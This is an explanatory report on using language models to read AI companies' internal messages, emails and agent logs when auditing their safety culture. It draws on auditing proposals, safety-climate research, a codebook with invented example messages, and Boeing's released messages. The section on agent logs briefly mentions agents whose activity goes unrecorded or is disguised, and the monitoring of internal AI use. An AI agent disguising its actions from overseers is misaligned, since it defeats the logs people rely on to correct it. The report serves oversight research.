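# Using AI models to audit AI companies' internal records for safety culture

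## What the proposal is and how far it has got

In an audit, such as the familiar audit of company accounts, a qualified party systematically checks an organisation's records, activities and claims against evidence, then reports how far others can rely on them. Researchers, legislators and some AI companies now propose that independent auditors examine how the firms building the most capable AI systems handle the dangers of their technology. The auditors would assess, among other things, safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as launching a product on time.

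Much of the evidence on safety culture is in a company's internal records: its non-public messages, emails, documents, meeting notes, decision logs and logs of its own AI use. A large company produces far more of these than any team of auditors could read. An auditor could instead use a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to go through them and pick out what people should look at. The model used this way is called the reading model. A short search in late 2026 found no published audit of an AI company that works this way, and no other detailed proposal for one. There is, however, a detailed case for auditing AI companies as whole organisations, and outsiders have carried out a first round of assessments, mostly of models.

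### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies consists of testing their models. Evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure the system's abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from the results about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said this gets harder as evaluators move from a single model to a full system and then to several systems acting together.

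Better tests would fix only part of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound test of one model can still mislead people about the company that built it. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the flagship product while nobody examines a riskier internal model or a variant built for one customer. The company may change the settings around an unchanged model, by enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter, so the tested configuration is no longer the one in use. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it take many actions over a long period. Finally, the company may defend its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed. The weights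 are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief could run them without any of the safeguards.

Their remedy is to audit the company as a whole. The auditor would look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, in which they include release decisions, incident response, the allocation of responsibility and safety culture. Governance matters partly because it affects how far the auditor can trust the other evidence. An auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what incentives, can better judge whether to believe it.

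Brundage and colleagues propose audits that combine verification and evaluation, both of which need deep access to non-public information. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for example that a company used the amount of computing power it reported. Evaluation measures systems and practices against a standard. Work on safety culture would be mostly evaluation, because companies make few claims about their culture that are precise enough to verify. If a company claims only to have "thought about safety before deploying this system", an auditor has almost nothing to check, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own promises.

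### Why internal records hold evidence of safety decisions

The many people involved in releasing a model make most of their requests to one another in writing. Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a safeguard fails on some requests. She reports it, a product manager asks whether the fix can wait, and someone senior decides that it can. The official release document may contain only the word "approved", but her message and its replies show the objection, who overruled it and why.

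Brundage and colleagues list sources that an auditor might ask for, including approval emails, request tickets, board minutes, decision logs and escalation threads, in which staff pass a problem up to someone with more authority. They worry that developers compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. Comparing a company's written policy with the threads about actual launches might reveal this, though the policy alone would not.

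These traces are incomplete, because people also settle things aloud and staff who expect an auditor may write differently. They would still add a good deal to what outsiders have now, largely the testimony of people who leave. David Robinson, who had overseen the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 launches, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay arguing that the problem is one of culture and lies deeper than specific rules or laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of the critique was correct.

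An admission like that from inside the company makes the testimony hard to dismiss, but it is one man's account, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. It also doesn't show how often OpenAI's managers overrule safety objections, or whether managers elsewhere do so less. An auditor with access to the records of OpenAI and another company could try to count the overruled objections at each.

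### The plan for organisation-wide audits

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. The paper has dozens of co-authors, not all of whom necessarily endorse every claim, according to a note on its first page.

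Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent audits for things that change faster. Auditors would assess slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A major training run, release or incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a company's public AI service.

Besides access to the models, the paper proposes giving auditors incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and letting them interview staff on matters the documents cover badly. Access this deep alarms companies, so the paper also proposes protections. Auditors might work on the company's premises under nondisclosure agreements, or use secure enclaves, which are hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. For information too sensitive to share, the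 paper suggests AI analysis, in which an AI system would summarise or paraphrase the material to remove the sensitive details and the auditor would see only the result.

The paper defines four assurance levels. Each is a grade of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, based on how much the auditor could see and the checks behind those conclusions.

| Assurance level | Length | Records and people open to the auditor | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
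|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, signed statements by management, some non-public information on the system under audit, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Also safety documentation, governance decision records, information on past incidents, interviews across several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
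| 3, high | Several years | Also continuous access to internal communications related to safety and security, and interviews with all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year (one estimate for levels 3 and 4) | Possibly early 2027, given investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also full access for several independently chosen audit teams, with unannounced inspections | As for level 3 | Possibly late 2027, given investment |

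At level 1 the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. A level 2 audit can find negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas the auditor samples, but it relies on the company not deceiving anyone. Level 3 should catch most concealment. Level 4 is meant to detect deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company, with the confidence that a treaty between states would require. The authors recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures, which are best taken as orders of magnitude.

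### How close this comes to having AI read staff messages

The paper does not propose using AI to read staff messages and judge a company's culture. It does not mention chat logs in its account of the risks that audits should cover or in its argument for auditing the whole company. An appendix on types of access comes closest, listing "emails, message threads, and call summaries on safety-relevant events", and level 3 adds the internal communications shown in the table. Both entries cover only communications that bear on safety. To learn about culture, auditors would use staff interviews and, at level 3, a "cross-functional safety culture assessment", though the paper does not specify how the assessment would be done. The AI summaries are meant to protect secrets, and the paper does not present them as a way to handle millions of messages.

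An audit in which a model reads all of a company's threads combines several parts of the plan in a way that Brundage and colleagues have not endorsed, but it is a fairly natural next step. Someone has to decide which communications are relevant to safety, and unless the auditor relies on the company's own selection, it needs some way of getting through everything. Such an audit would probably require access near level 3, which Brundage and colleagues call very difficult at present. Reading one year's archive once would require less than the continuous access they describe at that level, so a version of the audit might be feasible sooner than the rest of level 3.

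The nearest existing practice is managers' use of AI to read employees' messages. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, said on a podcast that he uses AI to analyse employees' Slack messages and find out what they are complaining about, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages*. If his account is right, it is already practical to run a model over a large company's messages, but he gives no evidence of how accurate the analysis is. He also uses it to learn what staff think, whereas an audit of safety culture would have to examine executives' conduct too.

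### Internal and external audit

An AI developer could have an internal audit unit read the messages. Many large companies have such a unit, which has some independence from the teams it checks and tells the board whether the company's controls work. At an AI developer, it might cover only the models, or whole systems and governance as well. The company might staff it with employees, hire an outside firm to run it, or mix the two. An advantage of using this unit is that the records never leave the company and the people who interpret them know the projects and the jargon.

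*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found almost no commitments to internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's wider governance procedures, including internal audit. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10%, and the other seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero. On external review, G42 scored 90% for promising annual audits. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly yearly third-party reviews, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The scores are based on published documents, so a company that scored zero may still have internal auditors. Anthropic's limit matters more for safety culture, because a review of procedure could confirm that a safety meeting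 took place before a launch without checking whether anyone at the meeting could have stopped the launch.

Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The objection is especially strong for culture, where the most important finding may concern the executives who control the audit unit's budget and its staff's careers. External auditors have a weaker version of the same problem when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income, and they want research into other ways of paying auditors. The two kinds of audit could also be combined, for example if an internal unit ran the AI model that reads the records every year and an outside auditor repeated the work on records it chose itself.

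### What companies have agreed to so far

According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist as of December 2025. Outside assessors focused on what models could do and paid comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture. Brundage and colleagues count among the first level 1 audits a review by METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage.

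In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document at the White House. NPR reported that it includes a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of what the assessors may see: saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with the researchers responsible. Staff messages are not on that list. The first assessments concern safeguards and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend).

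Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information that rests on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI therefore keeps a good deal of control over whether Apollo can publish what employees say, which is the evidence an audit of culture needs most. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. That access would presumably include at least the message channels that ordinary staff can read.

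The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that OpenAI supports, could go further by embedding outside evaluators in AI companies (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that outside testers can change a company's behaviour without other tools. Her doubt applies equally to audits of culture, because a finding that managers dismiss objections will change little unless a board, an insurer or a regulator acts on it.

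### The size of the reading task

The staff of a hypothetical company send 20 million messages a year, in 2 million threads averaging ten messages each. At one minute a thread, people would need about 33,000 hours to read them all, or a year's work for 18 or 19 full-time readers at 1,800 hours each. One minute is also quick for ten messages, and it leaves no time for a second opinion on difficult threads. At $50 an hour, a single pass would cost roughly $1.7 million, well above the $1 million low end of the estimate for an entire level 2 audit.

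People could read a random sample instead. Reading one thread in a hundred would mean 20,000 threads and about 333 hours, or a month's work for two readers. That would be enough to describe everyday habits, but it could miss rare events. If a manager overrules a serious safety objection in 200 of the 2 million threads, a sample of this size would contain two of those threads on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. Yet these may be the threads that matter most to the audit. An AI model can read all 2 million threads and pass the suspicious ones to people, but it will miss some and raise false alarms about others. No published audit gives error rates for an AI company's messages, so estimates have to come from fields that already analyse internal messages, chiefly legal document review and research on organisations.

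## Turning safety culture into questions that records can answer

Before a language model can sort 2 million threads (messages with their replies), the auditor has to tell it what to look for. "Find signs of a bad safety culture" is too vague, because two careful readers could follow that instruction and pick out quite different threads. The auditor needs a codebook, which defines the categories into which the model sorts threads and gives examples. The nuclear industry faced a similar problem more than thirty years ago, when it wanted to inspect safety culture soon after coining the term.

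### From Chernobyl to staff surveys

The term "safety culture" entered the nuclear industry through a 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident by INSAG, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The term spread before it had an agreed definition, so INSAG proposed one in the IAEA report *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The IAEA's 2016 standard, quoted in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), keeps nearly the same words but drops the reference to nuclear plants.

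INSAG assumed that attitudes, which nobody can observe directly, leave tangible signs, and it looked for those. The group also expected any organisation that read a general description of good practice to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more than a hundred pointed questions. An inspector could answer some of them from files, such as how often production needs interfere with scheduled training, or whether the number of outstanding deficiencies is rising. Others require a conversation, such as what a maintenance worker would do if he reached a step in a written procedure that he thought was a mistake.

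INSAG meant the questions for self-examination, not as a yes/no checklist. A codebook could be misused in the same way. Mökander (2023) warns in *Auditing of AI* that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes resources and creates a false sense of security. He also notes that safety auditors use interviews alongside their checklists.

"Safety climate" is a slightly older and narrower idea than safety culture. According to *SEIR model and simulation research on unsafe psychological state propagation*, the Israeli scholar Zohar proposed it in 1980 to describe the perception of safety that members of an organisation share. He later defined it as employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. A questionnaire can measure those perceptions at a given moment. Culture also includes habits and assumptions that staff may never put into words. Messages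 record what people did when a safety problem came up, which may differ from what they would say in a survey.

### How well surveys predict accidents

Surveys of safety climate don't predict accidents well enough for an auditor to rely on a questionnaire and skip the messages. Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show a link between climate and actual safety performance. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a modest one.

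Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of −0.14 between individuals' ratings of their workplace's safety climate and the number of accidents and injuries they had, across 27 samples with about 27,600 people. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so a negative figure means a better climate goes with fewer injuries. When researchers pooled the ratings within each work group and compared groups, the correlation was −0.39, across 13 samples with 421 groups. It was slightly stronger, at −0.42, where the injury figures came from medical or official records, so the group-level correlation probably doesn't come only from asking the same people about both climate and injuries.

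In many of the studies behind these figures, however, the injuries came before the survey, and people who have just seen a colleague get hurt will naturally think less of their employer's safety practices. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated injuries that came before the survey from those that came after. For groups, climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which did not separate individuals from groups, had found a stronger correlation for later injuries (−0.33) than for earlier ones (−0.22). Safety climate and injuries probably influence each other.

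A correlation of −0.24 means that survey scores account for about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups. The correlation also varies widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that its true value is between −0.65 and +0.18 in most settings, so in some workplaces a good score may predict nothing. The correlation was also weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods.

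For someone designing a codebook, the most useful survey result is that staff ratings of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, across 10 samples. This was the only part of the surveys whose link to injuries held up reliably across settings. Ratings of safety communication correlated at +0.19, meaning higher ratings went with more injuries, but that result came from only four small samples and could easily be chance. This suggests looking at what managers do with safety problems and paying less attention to how much the company talks about safety. The auditor should also report results by team, since group scores predicted injuries better than individual ones, and keep the date of every thread, because staff will write more anxiously after an incident whatever the culture was like before it.

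All this evidence comes from workplaces such as factories, hospitals and oil platforms, and the outcome studied was harm to the workers themselves. Most of the people an AI company might harm don't work there, and serious accidents have so far been too few to correlate with anything. Nobody has shown that a climate survey, let alone a count of message threads, predicts an AI company's safety failures.

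### The indicators in the EU's Code of Practice

AI companies have their own list in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) explains. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" around systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

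The chapter gives seven examples of indicators, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces in full. The table below sorts them by type of evidence, which the Code does not do.

| Indicator in the Code | What records can show | What takes a survey or interview |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | The announcements, and whether leaders refer to the framework when they make decisions | Whether staff believe them |
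| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Written challenges and the replies | Challenges that people kept to themselves |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules, reporting lines, appraisals | Whether risk assessors feel free to deliver bad news |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Only whether the company ran such a survey, and its results | The answers themselves |
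| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Number of reports, what followed each one, and how long it took | Whether people avoid the channels, and why |
| The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy | The notice and its date | Whether anyone trusts the policy |
| The company does not retaliate against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities | Dismissals, demotions or poor appraisals soon after a disclosure | Motives, and quiet forms of retaliation such as exclusion from meetings |

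Records contain evidence on nearly all of these indicators, but much better evidence on some than on others. The yearly notice about whistleblowing is the easiest to confirm and reveals the least about culture. For retaliation, the records may show a suspicious sequence of events, such as a disclosure in March and a demotion in May, but few managers would write down the reason for the demotion. A model reading the records will find the best material on the indicators about challenging decisions and acting on reports, because both involve exchanges between people that often happen in writing.

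The Code doesn't specify how many reports make a channel "actively used" or what counts as an appropriate response, so the auditor still has to define these terms precisely enough for two readers to agree.

### A codebook of four categories

A real codebook would have more categories and many more examples than the one below, but these four categories cover the exchanges in which safety competes with something else. Every message in the table is invented.

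| Category | Definition | Positive example (invented) | Near miss (invented) | What the auditor may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern raised | Someone describes a specific way in which a model, safeguard or decision could cause harm | "The filter misses about a fifth of the biology requests if you write them in Portuguese." | "This launch is a mess and I'm exhausted." | At least one person knew of this problem on this date |
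| Substantive answer | Someone able to act on the concern fixes the problem, gives a reason for leaving it, or names who will deal with it and by when | "We'll block those requests in Portuguese until the new filter is in. Inês has it, due Thursday." | "Great catch, thanks for flagging!" | The company engaged with the concern, whether or not it decided well |
| Test cut or moved for a deadline | Someone drops or shortens a planned safety test, or puts it off until after release, and the thread gives the schedule as the reason | "Two weeks of misuse testing won't fit before the 14th. Do four days now and the rest after launch." | "Skip the second run, it's the same prompts as Monday." | The schedule outweighed this test on this occasion |
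| Public claim conflicts with internal record | A public statement about safety and an internal record about the same system and period cannot both be true | Public: "Every model completes our full set of tests before release." Internal, on release day: "Four of the nine tests never ran." | "Test six failed on the March version", where the company released the April version, which passed | Someone at the company had information that contradicts the claim, though the person who made the claim may not have known |

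Near misses, the examples that almost fit a category, matter at least as much as the definitions. The complaint about a messy launch has the wording and tone of a safety concern, but it names no danger. It may still be a useful sign of overwork, which INSAG also asked about. An auditor who cares about overwork should give such complaints a separate category, because stretching "concern raised" to include them would make that count impossible to interpret.

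For each concern, the reading model should also note who received it. An engineer might tell a friend in a private chat that a safeguard doesn't work, but the friend may have no power to do anything about it. It would be unfair to count the friend's silence as the company's failure to respond. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) treats a culture of reporting hazards as one of the controls that keep a system safe, alongside its technical design and outside regulation. This control works only if reports reach someone who can act on them.

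A substantive answer can reject the objection. A manager who writes "we looked at this, the affected users can't reach that feature, so we're shipping" has answered, and she may be right. If the definition counted only agreement, the category would measure how often staff get their way, and a company could score well by giving in to every objection, including mistaken ones. The absence of a written answer is weak evidence by itself that an objection was ignored, because the manager may have answered in person. The label for such a thread should therefore be "no written answer found", which leaves it to a person to ask what happened.

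The category on tests has a close precedent in INSAG's report. The report's model safety policy gives nuclear safety priority over "the demands of production or project schedules" where necessary, and one of its questions for managers is whether they use a safety delay to show that safety comes first. An auditor should therefore also look for cases where a company postponed a launch to finish a test. Ten shortened tests look worse at a company that never postponed a launch than at one that postponed six. The auditor also needs to know how many tests the company had planned, because otherwise the companies that test the most will appear to be the least careful.

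Finding conflicts between public claims and internal records takes the most work, because the model has to compare a thread with something outside it. The auditor would first compile a dated list of the company's public safety claims. Edgar Schein, who wrote much of the standard theory of organisational culture, advised anyone who wants to understand a culture to look for conflicts between what an organisation openly does and the values it professes, and then to find out what is driving the behaviour (quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*). Such a conflict is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish that anybody lied.

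The model uses the categories only to label events, and people judge from those events whether the safety culture is good. The auditor has to test separately how accurately the model can apply the labels.

### What Boeing's messages revealed

Boeing is probably the best-known case in which the public read a company's internal messages about safety. Two of its 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2020 Boeing released more than a hundred pages of employees' messages, many of them about the MAX's flight simulators and how much training pilots would need. In 2018 one employee asked a colleague whether he would put his family on a MAX flown by simulator-trained pilots, and both said they wouldn't. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 insisted that the company would not allow regulators to require simulator training for pilots who moved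 over from the previous model.

The messages show that particular people had doubts on particular dates, and that there was strong commercial pressure against a training requirement. An outsider could have learned little of this from Boeing's policies. The remark about the family is a good test of the codebook's rule on recipients, because it expresses serious doubt, but privately, to a peer, and without naming a specific fault that anyone could fix. A model reading the messages should pass the remark to a person and should not count it as a concern that Boeing ignored.

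The messages don't show how common such doubts were. They are far from a random sample, because they became public through their relevance to investigations, and Boeing said they did not reflect the company it was or needed to be. They are also easy to misread. In a 2016 exchange made public some months earlier, the same chief technical pilot wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, his lawyers argued that he had been talking about a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A model would be right to flag this message as a possible conflict with what Boeing had told others, but an auditor would need to ask him what he meant before publishing it as a finding.

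Congress later ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by a panel of outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They used documents, surveys and interviews with more than 250 people. They found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the organisation over safety culture. Employees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, and safety procedures that kept changing confused some of them. The panel also found that engineers who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf could still face retaliation through their pay or layoff ranking.

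The pay and layoff rules were written down, so a model could have found them. Doubts about the reporting system would be harder to find, because people who doubt that it is safe to report a problem are unlikely to say so in a channel the company owns. The comparison between the messages and the panel's findings is imperfect, since the messages came mostly from 2013 to 2018 and the panel examined the company years later, after much had changed. Still, it fits the IAEA's approach to the related subject of security culture. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* covers surveys, interviews, document review and observation together.

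The nearest thing from an AI company may be the emails that became public through *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move from a nonprofit towards a profit-making company. In September 2017, two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over a future AI more capable than people. He replied that he had had enough, and that they should either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. Their email plainly raised a concern with someone able to act on it. Careful readers might disagree about whether his reply was a substantive answer, because he didn't discuss the danger they described, but staying a nonprofit would have removed the structure they objected to.

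This case is of little use for studying safety culture, because the lawsuit's exhibits don't show how OpenAI treats an engineer who objects to a launch. In them, the founders argue about who should control a young organisation, years before it had a product that managers could rush to release. Each side in a lawsuit also chooses exhibits that help its own argument.

### Why complaint counts mislead

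If an audit finds 200 written safety concerns at one company and 40 at another of the same size, the first company may be more dangerous. It may equally be the healthier of the two, because its staff notice problems and feel free to write about them, while staff at the second have learned to keep quiet.

Research in other fields supports this objection. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, compared hospital units and found more recorded medication errors in the better-led ones. She thought nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. In a large sample of American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that those with more internal whistleblowing reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, though these companies may also be better run in other ways. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail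 to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. In three small samples from their own analysis, groups that rated safety reporting more highly had fewer injuries afterwards, with a correlation of −0.30.

A count of recorded concerns depends on both how many worries people have and what share of them they write down. A rise could therefore come from more danger or from more candour, which call for opposite conclusions. The response rate, meaning the share of raised concerns that got a substantive answer, avoids much of this problem because it depends mainly on what the people in charge did once they knew. The injury research also points to what they did. INSAG took a similar view of how plants learn from their own mishaps, and counted the thoroughness of the reviews and "the strength of the corrective responses" among its important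 indicators.

Suppose staff at each of two companies have 400 safety worries in a year. At the first company, they write down 200 and managers answer 160 of those, a response rate of 80%. At the second, they write down 40 and managers answer 12, a response rate of 30%. The first company is far better in this example, as its response rate suggests, but it would look five times worse if we only counted written worries.

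But the response rate can mislead too. At a third company, staff also have 400 worries but write down only 40, choosing small, safe ones that their managers will be glad to fix. Managers answer 36. The response rate is 90%, the best of the three, but only 9% of all the worries get an answer, compared with 40% at the first company. The messages wouldn't reveal this, because the other 360 worries were never written down. An anonymous survey could estimate the missing number by asking people how often in the past year they had a safety concern and said nothing.

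The auditor can make the response rate harder to distort using the records alone. It can grade concerns by seriousness and calculate a separate rate for the most serious ones, or for those that challenge an executive's decision. Comparing the weeks before a launch with the rest of the year is especially useful, because the staff and managers are largely the same but the pressure is different. If managers answer 80% of serious concerns in an ordinary month and 35% in the two weeks before a release, differences in candour between companies can't explain the drop, though managers in a hurry may also be answering more concerns aloud instead of in writing.

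Managers who know that an auditor will calculate the rate may start to reply to everything. The rule that thanks alone don't count as an answer removes the easiest way to raise the rate. A promise to fix something by Thursday does count, so the auditor should sample such promises and check whether anyone kept them.

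## Obtaining the records and checking that none are missing

Missing records can change an audit's result without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's staff wrote down 200 safety concerns in a year and managers answered 100 of them, a response rate of 50%. If 50 of the unanswered concerns were in chats that have since disappeared, the auditor sees only 150 concerns and calculates a rate of 67%, which makes the company look better than it should. The auditor therefore needs to find out which records exist, secure the right to read them, and test whether the set it received is complete.

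### What each type of record shows

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts an auditor's sources into structural information (such as organisation charts and policies), procedural information (such as internal reports and descriptions of controls), operational information (from interviews, incident records and test results) and technical information (from logs, code and monitoring systems). Structural and procedural information mostly describes how a company is supposed to work. An audit of culture depends more on operational and technical records, because people and machines produce many of them during ordinary work, not for an auditor.

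| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Objections, hurried decisions and informal replies, with names and times | Whatever people settled aloud |
| Email | Decisions that involve executives, lawyers or outsiders | Quick exchanges that have moved to chat |
| Documents and their comments | The argument for a decision, and how it changed between drafts | Who actually read the final version |
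| Tickets | Each reported fault, its owner and the date it closed | Whether closing the ticket fixed the fault |
| Meeting transcripts | Spoken objections, and who overruled them | Unrecorded meetings, and the talk before and after |
| Release approvals | Who signed, when, and on what stated evidence | Pressure on the person who signed |
| Staff conversations with AI models | Doubts that people did not put to a colleague | Whether the person then did anything about them |
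| Agent logs | The instructions that staff gave to AI agents, and the agents' actions | Activity that the system failed to record, or that an agent disguised |

A single safety dispute is often spread over several of these. A tester's ticket may end with "won't fix", while her objection is in a chat, the manager's reason is in a meeting transcript, and the approval record contains only a signature. An auditor who obtained only the tickets would count the concern as ignored, even though the transcript may show that the manager gave a substantive answer.

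Conversations with AI models are the least familiar source. An engineer might ask the company's assistant whether it's normal to ship a safeguard with a certain failure rate, and never raise it with her manager. Her question shows that she had a doubt, and it may be more candid than anything she would post in a channel. But it shouldn't count as a concern that the company ignored, under the codebook's rule on recipients.

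### Why agent logs are becoming more important

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using software. Its log, or transcript, typically holds the instructions it received, the commands it ran and sometimes its written reasoning. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results.

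As agents take over such work, people have fewer reasons to write to one another about it. A manager who wanted to skip a slow test once had to ask an engineer, who could object in writing. Now the manager may be able to tell an agent to skip it, and the agent's log may be the only record of the instruction. An audit confined to messages between people would then find fewer skipped tests each year, even if the company was skipping more of them.

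The essay raises the concern that companies largely fail to monitor this internal use, and recommends that they log all of it, analyse the logs for signs of misbehaviour and follow up on worrying patterns. This concern is based on a review of public materials, so some companies may log more than they disclose. Where logs exist, the follow-up is good evidence about culture, because an auditor can see how long it took a person to look at a warning about an agent and whether the agent kept running in the meantime.

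### What could give an auditor access

So far, outsiders have mostly gained access to non-public information through contracts negotiated separately with each company. Brundage and colleagues note that other outsiders rarely see the terms and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A contract can cover any record the two sides agree on, including every staff message, which no other current route so clearly allows. But the company can refuse. A contract for the audit described here would have to name the message systems and dates it covers, let the reading model process whole archives and not just search results, and require the company to suspend automatic deletion.

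Illinois will require audits by law, which goes further than a voluntary contract. Its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest from a research group. The law covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

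The access clause doesn't name staff messages, but two other provisions give an auditor good arguments for seeing some of them. The audit report must assess internal controls, including whether the company has empowered the senior people responsible for them. Threads in which colleagues accept or override a head of safety's decisions might show whether she has real power, which an organisation chart can't. The same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Whether an executive spoke in good faith depends on what he knew, and his messages may be the best evidence of that. Both arguments support access to particular threads more than to a whole archive, and a company could dispute that even those are necessary.

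The European Union's AI Act gives its powers to the European Commission, not to private auditors. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider of general-purpose AI to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. That could in principle include messages about a specific risk, but the Commission has to state the purpose of its request and specify what it wants, so a request for all of a company's chats would be hard to justify. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access, including to source code. The EU's Code of Practice also obliges signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT reports, but that commitment concerns the evaluation of models.

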